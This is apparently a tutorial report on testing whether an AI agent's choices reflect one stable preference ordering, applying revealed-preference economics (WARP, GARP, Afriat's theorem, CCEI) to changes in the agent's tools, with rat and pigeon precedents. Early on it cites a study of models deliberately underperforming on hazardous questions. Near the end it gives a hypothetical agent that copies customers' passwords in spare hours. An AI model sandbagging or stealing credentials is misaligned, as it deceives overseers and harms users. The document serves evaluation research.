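# Testing an AI agent's preferences by changing what its tools let it do

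## Why changing an agent's tools resembles changing prices

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running code, searching the web and editing files, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Researchers can study an agent's preferences by watching what it does. They can also change what it is able to do, by adding a tool, giving a hint or disabling an action, and check whether its choices change as they would if it had a single stable ranking of results. The idea comes from consumer economics, where economists test a shopper's preferences by observing what the shopper buys as prices change.

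Suppose a coding agent never writes documentation. It may prefer every other use of its time, or it may write so slowly that a page takes most of a day. Either explanation would account for the missing documentation, so observing the agent longer in the same setting won't show which is right. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring what models tend to do as distinct from what they can do, lists this confusion among the faults of existing tests, because a score meant to measure a tendency also reflects ability when situations vary in difficulty.

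Tests of ability have the opposite problem. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, a failed test shows inability only if the system was trying. Even then, it may have failed for an unrelated reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question.

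A partial remedy is to measure ability separately. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), a study of models that overstep what their users authorized, does this for selective underperformance, in which a model does worse on hazardous questions than it could. The study used an explicit instruction to produce this behavior. Without the instruction, models answered 79.1% to 89.1% of the hazardous questions correctly. With it, their accuracy on harmless questions was almost unchanged. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for their wrong answers to hazardous questions under the instruction.

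Checking whether an agent can do a task doesn't show how much else the agent must give up to do it, which often determines whether it does the task. An agent that needs ten hours to write a page of documentation can write one, but it seldom would if it had only twelve hours.

### Terms and a working example

A *tool* is a function the agent can call to act or to get information, such as a search engine, a debugger or a file editor. An *outcome* is a result the experimenter assumes the agent cares about, described without reference to the tool that produced it. For example, a fixed bug is the same outcome whichever program located it. The *feasible set* contains all the outcomes the agent could bring about in a given situation. The *capability frontier* is the outer edge of this set, where getting more of one outcome means giving up some of another.

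A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes that is complete and has no cycles. The ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Because it has no cycles, an agent that ranks A above B and B above C does not rank C above A.

*Revealed preference* is the inference from choices to such a ranking. If the agent chose one outcome while another was feasible, it ranks the chosen one at least as high. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, points out that people can choose without any preference, for example by tossing a coin, so the useful question is whether a preference could account for their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, apply the term to language models in this thin sense, meaning a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them avoid the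 question of whether models feel anything. They also made their 20 models carry out their choices, so a model that chose to alphabetize 5 lists instead of 10 then had to alphabetize the 5.

Those menus held two items, whereas a frontier offers many combinations. Its slope is the rate at which the agent must trade one result for the other. Suppose an agent has 12 hours to divide between fixing bugs and writing pages of documentation. Without special tools, each bug or page takes 2 hours. A debugger cuts the time per bug to 1 hour and leaves the time per page unchanged. A drafting tool instead cuts the time per page to 1 hour and leaves the time per bug unchanged.

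| Tools | Hours per bug | Hours per page | Most bugs | Most pages | Hours for 2 bugs and 5 pages | Hours for 5 bugs and 2 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Debugger | 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Drafting tool | 2 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Let $b$ be the number of bugs and $p$ the number of pages. The frontier is the line $b + 2p = 12$ with the debugger and $2b + p = 12$ with the drafting tool. These are budget lines, with hours in place of money. OpenStax's textbook section *How Changes in Income and Prices Affect Consumption Choices* explains that a rise in the price of baseball bats makes the budget line rotate inward "as if on a hinge", because a shopper who buys no bats can still afford as much of everything else as before. Giving the debugger to an agent with no tools rotates the line outward in the same way.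 The end at 6 pages and no bugs stays fixed, while the other end moves from 6 bugs to 12. Swapping the debugger for the drafting tool changes the hours needed for both bugs and pages, so the line rotates about the point that the two frontiers share, 4 bugs and 4 pages. An extra page means giving up 2 bugs before the swap and half a bug after it.

Economists applied the idea of a price to things that aren't sold long before anyone built such agents. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe households that value things they make for themselves out of purchased goods, time and skill. These things have only a "shadow price", which depends on what it costs the household to produce them. Their example is music. A person who listens to a lot of good music tends to want more of it, which Stigler and Becker explain by a change in shadow price rather than the usual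 change in taste. Practice makes each hour of listening yield more appreciation, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and the person consumes more of it. A debugger similarly lowers the shadow price of a bug fix, though that application is not theirs.

They acknowledged that stable taste is an assumption that "does not permit of direct proof", and they defended it by its usefulness. Its weakness is that an economist who may suppose any hidden shadow price can reconcile stable tastes with almost any behavior. An experimenter who sets an agent's tools and measures the resulting costs has much less room to do so, which is the main attraction of the design.

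Several benchmarks already give agents budgets of roughly this kind. They measure how well agents use those budgets, and treating them as models for a study of preference is this report's interpretation. In the agentic part of *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), an agent faces several problems with one shared allowance of actions. Each counted action uses one unit. The agent sees how many units remain, and the software blocks further counted actions when none are left. The agent must also declare which problem it is working on (this uses no units), so the experimenters can see how it divided the allowance between easy, medium and hard problems.

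*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) charges different amounts for different actions, from cheap local operations up to asking a human, which costs the most. It also specifies the goal the agent should pursue, which is to maximize the reward for a correct answer minus a multiple of the total cost, with an infinite penalty for overspending. A revealed-preference test instead assumes no particular goal and checks whether any preference ordering could explain the agent's choices.

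*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) changed the prices of tools, introduced new tools and varied the budget. It set a price for each tool call, but a frontier depends on the prices of outcomes, which can be quite different. If a search costs 3 units and finds the answer half the time, an answer costs 6 units on average.

Working with real tools also eases a difficulty in applying the economics to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes an agent chooses from explicit budget sets, whereas tests of language models treat the prompt's context as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. Removing a real tool, such as a debugger, constrains what the agent can do regardless of what its prompt contains.

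### The weak axiom and a violation of it

The simplest test of whether choices could come from one ordering is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, or WARP. If an agent chooses A when B is feasible, it does not choose B when A is feasible, ties aside. For budget lines the axiom has a compact form, which Border gives for a consumer who spends the whole budget. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the lists of costs in two situations and $x_0$ and $x_1$ the different combinations chosen in them, and let $c \cdot x$ be the total cost of a combination. Then

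$$c_0 \cdot x_1 \le c_0 \cdot x_0 \;\Rightarrow\; c_1 \cdot x_0 > c_1 \cdot x_1.$$

If the second combination was available to the agent in the first situation, the first combination must have been unavailable in the second.

Now suppose that with the debugger the agent fixes 2 bugs and writes 5 pages, and that with the drafting tool it fixes 5 bugs and writes 2 pages. Each choice uses all 12 hours. But 5 bugs and 2 pages would have taken only 9 hours with the debugger, and 2 bugs and 5 pages only 9 hours with the drafting tool. The agent passed over each combination when it took 9 hours and chose it when it took 12, which violates WARP. Indifference between the two combinations would not explain these choices if the agent values extra fixed bugs at all. With the debugger, it could have fixed 5 bugs, written 2 pages, and used the remaining 3 hours to fix 3 more bugs, which it would have preferred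 to what it chose.

Another agent fixes 8 bugs and writes 2 pages with the debugger, then fixes 2 bugs and writes 8 pages with the drafting tool. Its behavior changes more, but it passes the test. Either combination would have taken 18 hours with the other tool, which was more than the agent had, so it never turned down what it later chose. A large shift in what an agent does when its tools change is therefore not, by itself, a sign that its preferences have changed.

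Passing, however, proves little with only two frontiers. Each frontier has seven whole-number combinations that use all 12 hours, so there are 49 possible pairs of choices, and only 8 violate WARP. An agent that picked at random from these combinations would pass about 84% of the time. With more frontiers, economists use the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which extends the test to chains of choices and allows ties. They also use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how close the choices come to satisfying GARP.

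WARP comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out what Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, call an "entirely behavioral foundation" for consumer theory. Samuelson took the goods a person bought on a second occasion and priced them at the first occasion's prices, the same step that produced the figure of 9 hours above. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe the axiom as a test of the simplest form of the hypothesis that consumers maximize utility.

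### What a tool, a hint or a disabled action does to the feasible set

An added tool gives an agent new options or reduces the work that an existing option takes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on preparing for AI systems that escape human control, calls the resources and opportunities that an environment gives a system "affordances". Examples include internet access and the ability to run code. If the agent keeps everything it had before, WARP implies that it should either repeat its old choice or choose something that the new tool made possible. Suppose it fixed 3 bugs and wrote 3 pages without tools. If it then receives the debugger, writes 6 pages and fixes nothing, it violates WARP, because it has chosen a combination that it could have had before and turned down, even though its old choice is still available and now takes less work.

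A correct hint reduces the work needed to get a result or makes the result achievable for the first time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines *assistance* in a way that covers both cases, as a change in the task input that, with the system's own state held fixed, reduces the work needed to hit a target or improves performance within a given amount of work. Hints tend to be narrower than tools. A line naming the faulty file might cut the time for one bug from 2 hours to half an hour and not help with the others. This puts a kink in the frontier, whereas a debugger would rotate the whole frontier. For a bug that the agent could not have found in 12 hours, the hint adds an outcome to the set of achievable outcomes.

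Disabling an action removes an outcome if the agent has no other way to reach it. If the agent has another way, the outcome takes more work, as if its price had risen. An agent that loses its file editor but can still change files from the command line will work more slowly. If it loses both, it can no longer edit the code. The prediction is that an agent will repeat its earlier choice if that choice is still available and takes the same amount of work. Border gives the smallest example of a failure, in which someone picks $x$ from $x$, $y$ and $z$, then picks $y$ when only $x$ and $y$ remain. An agent would do the same if it fixed a bug when it could also have written a page or run a security scan, then wrote the page instead once the experimenter disabled the scan.

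### What the comparison with prices assumes

The analogy with prices depends on three assumptions. First, the experimenter has to know the frontier. A shopper can read the price of bread from its label, but the frontier is hard to determine if the agent misuses its tools and achieves less than a better user could with them. Second, the change has to affect only what is feasible, which fails if the agent also takes a new tool as a sign of what the user expects. Third, the agent has to value an outcome the same however it was produced. Bread is the same bread at a higher price, but the agent may not value a page it wrote with the drafting tool as much as a page it wrote without one.

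## The case that one ordering can be tested on any feasible set

If those three assumptions hold, the test economists use on shoppers' choices also applies to the agent's. Economists have proved that a single ranking can account for a set of choices if and only if the choices pass a check for cycles. The check uses only what was feasible in each situation and what the agent chose, so it doesn't require money prices or straight budget lines.

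### Chains of choices and Afriat's theorem

WARP compares choices two at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that involves three. Suppose an agent divides 12 hours among fixing bugs, writing pages and running security scans, once with each of three sets of tools. With set A, a bug takes 2 hours, a page 1 and a scan 1.5. With set B, a bug takes 1.5 hours, a page 2 and a scan 1. With set C, a bug takes 1 hour, a page 1.5 and a scan 2. The table shows how many hours each of the agent's three choices would take with each set.

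| Tools | 4 bugs and 4 pages | 4 pages and 4 scans | 4 bugs and 4 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 12 (chosen) | 10 | 14 |
| Set B | 14 | 12 (chosen) | 10 |
| Set C | 10 | 14 | 12 (chosen) |

No two of these choices violate WARP, but together they imply a circular ranking. With set A, the agent chose bugs and pages when it could have done pages and scans with 2 hours to spare, so it ranks bugs and pages above pages and scans. By the same reasoning, its choice with set B shows that it ranks pages and scans above bugs and scans, and its choice with set C shows that it ranks bugs and scans above bugs and pages.

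GARP rules out such circles, whatever their length. Let $c_t$ be the list of costs in situation $t$, and $x_t$ the agent's choice there. The agent directly reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$ if it could have afforded $x_s$ at the time, that is, if $c_t \cdot x_s \le c_t \cdot x_t$. Several direct preferences in a row form a chain. GARP requires that

$$\text{if a chain leads from } x_t \text{ to } x_s, \text{ then } c_s \cdot x_t \ge c_s \cdot x_s.$$

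If the agent's choices rank $x_t$ at least as high as $x_s$, then $x_t$ must not have cost less than $x_s$ when the agent chose $x_s$. Equal costs are fine, because the agent may be indifferent. Chains of choices matter only when there are three or more kinds of outcome. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023), which reports this test on a worm with 302 neurons, notes that with two goods an indirect violation never occurs without a direct one.

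The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that GARP captures everything that maximizing utility implies for a finite record of choices. A *utility function* gives each combination a number, and a higher number means a higher place in the ranking. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate and train language models, and states Afriat's as an equivalence. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every one of them the best the agent could afford. (On a concave function, the average of two combinations scores at least as high as the average of their scores.) Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of situations,

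$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, c_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the choice in situation $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of one more hour in that situation. If $x_s$ would have taken 3 hours more than $x_t$, it can be worth at most $3\lambda_t$ more than $x_t$. If it would have taken 3 hours less, it must be worth at least $3\lambda_t$ less. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist.

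Any agent with one ordering passes the test. The theorem is valuable because it also proves the converse, that some ordering can explain the choices of any agent that passes. Andrews concludes that once a model passes, no further test of the same data can reject it as irrational in this sense. The experimenter doesn't need a list of right answers. Andrews suggests dividing time across tasks as one setting for the test.

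The theorem relies on an assumption economists call *local nonsatiation*, which means that close to every combination there is another that the agent strictly prefers. Without it, the agent could be indifferent between all outcomes, and any choices it made would be consistent with its preferences.

### Scoring a violation

Data either pass or fail GARP, and one careless choice among hundreds is enough to fail. Afriat proposed the CCEI in 1973 to measure how serious the failure is. The experimenter shrinks every budget by the same factor $e$ and counts $x_t$ as preferred to $x_s$ only if $x_s$ would have fitted in the smaller budget, that is, if $c_t \cdot x_s \le e \, c_t \cdot x_t$. Lowering $e$ discards the weaker evidence of preference first. The CCEI is the highest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear.

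The agent that violated WARP chose 2 bugs and 5 pages the first time, and 5 bugs and 2 pages the second. Each time, the other combination would have taken 9 of its 12 hours. At $e = 0.9$ the budget is 10.8 hours, which still covers the 9, and the contradiction remains. It disappears when the budget falls to 9 hours, so the CCEI is $9/12 = 0.75$. The circle of three choices above has a CCEI of $10/12$, or about 0.83.

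Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the score as a measure of waste. A score of 0.75 means that, whatever the agent's utility function, in at least one situation it could have done as well by its own standards in about 25% less time. In the example, if the agent ranks 2 bugs and 5 pages at least as high as 5 bugs and 2 pages, it wasted 3 hours when it had the drafting tool. If it ranks 5 bugs and 2 pages at least as high, it wasted 3 hours when it had the debugger.

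Their interpretation also helps when the record is incomplete. A grocer sees only part of what a shopper spends, but a sensible shopper still buys groceries economically, to leave money for other things. Likewise, an agent may spend hours on work the experimenter doesn't record, but it should still do the recorded work in as few hours as it can.

Andrews notes that in examples with round numbers, the CCEI can be 1 even though the agent's choices violate GARP. Suppose the agent fixes 4 bugs and writes 4 pages with the debugger, then fixes 5 bugs and writes 2 pages with the drafting tool. With the debugger, the second combination would have taken only 9 hours, so the agent ranks 4 and 4 strictly higher. With the drafting tool, both combinations take exactly 12 hours and the agent chose 5 and 2, which violates GARP. But any cut in the budget, however small, puts 4 and 4 out of reach with the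 drafting tool, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such cases have zero probability if the experimenter draws the prices at random from continuous distributions, provided that the agent spends its whole budget and that each choice depends only on its own prices and income. An experimenter should therefore avoid tools that make a task take exactly 1 or 2 hours. Andrews also describes an alternative index, which measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent's inconsistencies. It is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly.

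### Curved and dented frontiers

Afriat's theorem assumes that budget lines are straight, but capability frontiers seldom are. If an agent fixes the easy bugs first, each further bug takes more work, so its frontier curves. A hint about one bug adds a kink. A tool that takes time to set up makes part of the frontier bend inward, because the tool saves more time than its setup takes only if the agent uses it heavily.

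Forges and Minelli removed the assumption in a 2006 working paper, published in 2009. They write the feasible set in situation $k$ as the combinations $x$ for which $g_k(x) \le 0$. The function $g_k$ is continuous, increases when the amounts of all outcomes increase, and equals 0 at the agent's choice $x_k$. For an agent with a time limit, $g_k(x)$ can be the hours that $x$ would take minus the hours available. If the frontier is straight, $g_k(x)$ is $c_k \cdot (x - x_k)$, which is Afriat's original case.

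The feasible set has to meet only mild conditions. It must be bounded and include its edge, it must allow the agent to produce at least a little of everything, and if it contains a combination, it must contain every smaller one. For any such set, the experimenter can find a suitable $g_k$ by calculating how much to stretch or shrink the set to bring $x$ to its edge. The set can reflect several limits at once, such as 12 hours and 100 paid searches, and its frontier need not bulge outward.

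The test itself uses a square table, or matrix, with a row for each situation and a column for each choice. The entry in row $k$ and column $j$ is $g_k(x_j)$. If it is negative, the agent could have had $x_j$ in situation $k$ with something to spare. If it is zero, $x_j$ was exactly on the frontier, and if it is positive, $x_j$ was out of reach. A violation of GARP is a loop, from $k$ to $j$ and eventually back to $k$, whose entries include at least one negative number and no positive ones. For the agent that scored 0.75, and for the agent that fixed 8 bugs and wrote 2 pages with the debugger and then did the reverse with the drafting tool, the matrices are

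$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left one has a loop of two negative entries. The right one has none.

To prove that the test works, Forges and Minelli start from an agent that has a suitable utility function, and suppose that a chain of choices leads from $x_k$ to $x_j$. Utility can't rise along the chain, so $x_k$ is worth at least as much as $x_j$. Now suppose $g_j(x_k)$ were negative, so that $x_k$ was strictly within the limits of situation $j$. By local nonsatiation, some option close to $x_k$ would also be feasible in situation $j$ and strictly better than $x_k$. That option would be better than $x_j$ too, so the agent's choice of $x_j$ would contradict the assumption that it maximizes utility. Therefore a utility maximizer never produces a bad loop.

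The converse needs numbers $v_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that $v_j \le v_k + \lambda_k g_k(x_j)$ for every pair. Forges and Minelli take their existence from a known result about matrices without bad loops. When there are no ties, the experimenter can construct the numbers directly. Because there are no loops, the choices can be listed so that each comes before everything it beats. The experimenter then works down the list, giving each new choice $x_k$ a value $v_k$ low enough that $v_k \le v_j + \lambda_j g_j(x_k)$ for every choice $x_j above it, and then a $\lambda_k$ large enough that $v_j \le v_k + \lambda_k g_k(x_j)$ for those same choices. A large enough $\lambda_k$ always exists because the choices above $x_k$ were out of reach in situation $k$, so $g_k$ is positive for them.

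From these numbers Forges and Minelli construct the utility function

$$v(x) = \min_k \{ v_k + \lambda_k g_k(x) \}.$$

At the choice $x_j$, every term in the braces is at least $v_j$, and the term for situation $j$ equals $v_j$ because $g_j(x_j) = 0$. So $v(x_j) = v_j$. For any other option $x$ that was feasible in situation $j$, $g_j(x) \le 0$, so the term for situation $j$ is at most $v_j$, and so is the minimum, $v(x)$. In every situation, then, no feasible option has a higher value than the agent's choice, which completes the proof.

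For the agent with the right-hand matrix, $v_1 = v_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ will do. Adding 12 to the result, which doesn't affect the ranking, gives

$$v(b, p) = \min(b + 2p, \; 2b + p).$$

With the debugger, $b + 2p$ can't exceed 12, and 8 bugs and 2 pages reach that limit. With the drafting tool, $2b + p$ can't exceed 12, and 2 bugs and 8 pages reach it.

Now take away both tools and give the agent a template generator, which takes 4 hours to set up and then cuts the time for a page from 2 hours to half an hour. A bug still takes 2 hours. The hours needed for $b$ bugs and $p$ pages are

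$$2b + \min(2p, \; 4 + p/2),$$

since the agent can always ignore the generator. Setting it up pays from the third page on. Among the combinations that take exactly 12 hours are 6 bugs and no pages, 4 bugs and 2 pages, 3 bugs and 4 pages, 2 bugs and 8 pages, and no bugs and 16 pages. A page costs one bug at first and only a quarter of a bug once the generator is running, so the frontier dents inward where the two rates meet.

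Suppose the agent that fixed 2 bugs and wrote 5 pages with the debugger now ignores the generator, fixes 4 bugs and writes 2 pages. This would have taken 8 hours with the debugger, so one entry in the matrix is $8 - 12 = -4$. With the generator, the agent's earlier choice would have taken 4 hours for the bugs and 6.5 for the setup and pages, so the other entry is $10.5 - 12 = -1.5$. Both entries are negative, so the agent has violated GARP, and the test detects this despite the dent in the feasible set.

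Replacing the dented frontier with a straight line between its ends would be a mistake, because the line would put 4 bugs and 4 pages within reach with the generator, when they take 14 hours. Suppose an agent chooses 4 bugs and 4 pages with the debugger, and 4 bugs and 2 pages with the generator. It does less the second time because it has no time to do more. An experimenter using the straight line would conclude that the agent had turned down 2 more pages that it had time for, and would record a violation.

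Curved frontiers can even reveal a taste for specializing, which can't show up on straight budgets because any choices there that satisfy GARP also fit a concave utility function. Forges and Minelli show how to look for this taste on smooth frontiers that bulge outward. The experimenter tests the choices for GARP on the true frontiers, then again after replacing each frontier with its tangent line at the agent's choice. If the choices pass the first test but fail the second, some utility function explains them, but no concave one does.

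### Lists of actions

Many of an agent's decisions are between actions, such as running the code, searching the web or asking the user, rather than between amounts. Marcel Richter's 1966 theorem, which Forges and Minelli summarize, covers these too. The budget sets can be any non-empty subsets of a given set of options, and a generalized version of the axiom is still necessary and sufficient for the existence of a preference that explains the choices. Richter's proof doesn't construct this preference, but that hardly matters with a short list of actions, because an experimenter can draw an arrow from each chosen action to every action the agent passed over and look for a loop.

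The experimenter can no longer assume that more is better, because writing code, running a search and asking a question aren't larger or smaller amounts of the same thing. Without that assumption, indifference between all actions would explain any choice the agent makes. The experimenter must therefore either assume that the agent is never indifferent between two actions or find every action it would be willing to take from a given list.

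The most convenient test for a list is what the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha, or the *contraction condition*: removing an option that the agent didn't choose must not change its choice. If $C(S)$ is the choice from menu $S$, and removing other options from $S$ leaves a smaller menu $T$, then $C(T) = C(S)$. To run the test, an experimenter lets the agent act, disables an action it didn't take, restores the starting state and lets it act again. The agent that stopped fixing a bug when the experimenter disabled a security scan fails this test.

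If the agent picks exactly one action from every possible menu, the contraction condition is enough to guarantee a single ordering. One action beats another if the agent picks it when only those two are available. Three actions can't beat each other in a circle, because the agent picks one of them when all three are available, and by the condition that action must beat both of the others. Ruling out circles of three also rules out larger circles, so the actions form one ordering, and the agent's choice from any menu is the action that beats all the others on it.

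Language-model agents complicate this, because they often act differently when the same task is run twice. A single changed choice may be chance. The corresponding condition for probabilities is *regularity*: adding an option can't make an existing option more likely. For any option $x$ on menu $S$ and any new option $z$,

$$P(x \mid S \cup \{z\}) \le P(x \mid S).$$

Suppose an agent can either search the web or run the code, and it searches in 30% of runs. If it searches in 45% of runs when the experimenter also lets it ask the user, it violates regularity. An agent that draws a complete ranking of the actions at random for each run and takes the top available one can't do this. Whenever searching ranks highest of the three actions, it also ranks highest of the original two, so adding the third can't increase its share. An increase is a sign of menu dependence, if there are enough runs to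 rule out chance.

The hypothesis that an agent draws its ranking at random on each run is weaker than the hypothesis that it has one stable ordering. For experiments on animals, *Making sense of monkey business* (Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck, 2021) distinguishes three hypotheses: the subject always maximizes one utility function, its average choices look as if it does, or it maximizes a utility function drawn at random. If an agent's choices vary from run to run, an experimenter should choose among the same hypotheses before collecting the data.

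### Rats that paid in lever presses

Animal experiments offer a precedent for setting prices in effort. In the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues began to treat laboratory rats as consumers. *Experimenting to Demonstrate the Law of Demand* (Maloney, 2004) describes the usual setup, in which a rat has an income of a fixed number of lever presses to spend on two drinks. The price of a drink is the number of presses it takes to get a given amount. Experimenters usually change the price by changing how much each press delivers, because the animals learn new prices faster that way.

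*Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) reported that animals consumed more of the goods that became cheaper and less of those that became more expensive. *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice* (Rachlin, Green and colleagues, 1976) found the same in two series of experiments with rats. The test of an ordering is stricter and depends on a *compensated* price change, in which the experimenter adjusts the budget along with the prices so that the old combination uses up exactly the new budget. The new budget line then rotates about the animal's old choice, and by WARP the animal must not buy less of the good that became relatively cheaper. *Demand curves for animal consumers* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues) found that demand fell as prices rose, both with and without this compensation.

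*Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes a direct test of WARP on four pigeons that worked for food. Once each bird's behavior had settled, the experimenters gave it half of its usual food free and halved its wage, so it could still get the same amount of food by doing the same amount of work. Working more would have violated WARP, because the bird would have been choosing an option it had already turned down. None of the four birds worked more. Further tests at four wage rates gave the same result except at the highest wage, where the birds' behavior was unstable or their preferences had shifted.

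They also report failures. A rat choosing between root beer and Tom Collins mix changed its consumption after a compensated price change, but didn't fully change back when the old prices returned. Its root beer consumption differed significantly between the two periods with identical prices ($t = 3.13$ with 18 degrees of freedom), which suggests that it had formed a habit. When the goods were food and water, sharp rotations of the budget line disrupted the rats' behavior so badly that hungry and thirsty animals left part of their budget unspent and lost weight. With an AI agent, unlike a rat, an experimenter can prevent habits from carrying over by starting it afresh before each choice.

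*The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats* (Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear, 1999) studies how strongly rats respond to the price of alcohol. It doesn't test WARP, but it reports enough figures to apply the axiom to individual rats. One rat had 80 presses a day, each worth 0.05 ml of a strawberry or an orange drink, and took an average of 3.21 ml of strawberry and 0.79 ml of orange. The experimenters then doubled the orange serving to 0.1 ml and cut the budget to 73 presses, just enough for the old combination. The rat switched to 1.67 ml of strawberry and 3.96 ml of orange. That combination would have taken about 113 presses at the old serving sizes, more than the 80 it had, so the rat had never turned it down and its choices satisfy WARP.

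Their table allows ten such comparisons, two for each of five rats, and nine are consistent with WARP. The exception is a rat whose alcoholic drink came to require twice as many presses. After the change, it used only about 101 of its 152 presses, and what it drank would have taken 65 of the 80 presses it had before. It had therefore turned down that combination earlier, but now chose it over its old one, which was still within its budget, give or take a press. But the sessions were limited to 45 minutes. If the rat ran out of time, its budget of presses was not the real limit on what it could choose, and there may have been no violation.

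These are averages over 10 to 32 days, so they describe the rats' average choices and not their choices on each day. The test is also easy to pass because each comparison uses only two budgets.

*Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015) examines how rats choose while spending a budget, which they do one choice at a time, as agents do. Eight rats poked their noses into a hole to get chocolate or vanilla soymilk, and each serving took three to five pokes. The rats had to learn each budget by experience, so the experimenters kept it fixed for ten daily sessions. A compensated budget changed the rats' choices from early in the session, long before the extra pokes could have made a difference. Van Wingerden and colleagues suggest that the size of the budget affects how much the animals value each drink relative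 to the other. This result need not contradict a stable ordering, because a fixed ranking of whole days' consumption can put a different mix first when the budget is larger, and an animal that knows its budget can start on that mix at once. An experimenter testing an agent should therefore apply the test to the final combination, not to the first few actions.

### What a passing score leaves open

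If an agent passes, some utility function explains its choices, but usually many others explain them equally well. For the agent that swapped 8 bugs and 2 pages for 2 bugs and 8 pages, the construction gave $\min(b + 2p, 2b + p)$. The function $\sqrt{b} + \sqrt{p}$ also fits, and makes each of those choices the single best one available. The two functions can imply different choices when the tools change. Suppose a better debugger cuts the time for a bug to half an hour while a page still takes 2 hours. An agent maximizing the first function would fix 24 bugs and write no pages, while one maximizing the second would fix 20 bugs and write one page.

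Forges and Minelli show that an experimenter who may use any frontier in their class can make the agent choose directly between two combinations, $y$ and $z$, by making feasible only what is no larger than $y$ or no larger than $z$. If the agent always prefers more and the experimenter knows everything it would accept from every such set, only one ordering fits. No finite experiment can achieve this, but a growing series of experiments can approach it.

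Passing also doesn't show that an agent reasons. Katzen and colleagues found that worms' choices between two kinds of bacteria satisfied GARP, and they stress that such consistency neither requires reasoning nor proves it.

Consistency is also no evidence that the goal is good. Andrews points out that any model that satisfies such axioms could still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. An agent that used its spare hours to copy customers' passwords, and cut back only when copying took more time, could score a perfect 1.

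## The stronger claim that varied environments reveal the goal itself

Choices that pass GARP usually fit many utility functions. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward from its behavior, aims to find the one the agent actually has. Several of its theorems imply that an experimenter can recover the reward almost completely by changing what the agent's actions do and watching how it responds. But the experimenter has to assume much more about how the agent chooses than GARP requires.

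### States, actions, transitions and reward

The theory divides a task into steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, such as "the bug is still there and the agent hasn't located it". The agent takes an *action*, such as running the debugger, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities called *transitions*. The *reward* is a number for how much the agent values being in a state, or taking a particular action there. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now. A *policy* gives the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward. The *environment* consists of the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, but not the reward.

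A utility function ranks final results, such as 8 bugs and 2 pages, while a reward is spread over the steps that lead to them. The transitions determine the capability frontier, so a debugger moves the frontier by changing what happens when the agent tries to find a bug.

### What one environment leaves open

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the set of all rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. For an environment $E$ and a policy $\pi$, this set is

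$$K(E,\pi) = \{R : (P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \text{ for every action } a\},$$

with each state's reward also kept between a known minimum and maximum. $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, $P_\pi$ is the table for the actions the agent actually takes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total discounted reward from each state onward. Each inequality therefore requires that the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

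The set always contains more than one reward, because adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes what an agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. A constant reward also fits any behavior, because an agent that values all states equally may do anything. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only when the true reward isn't constant.

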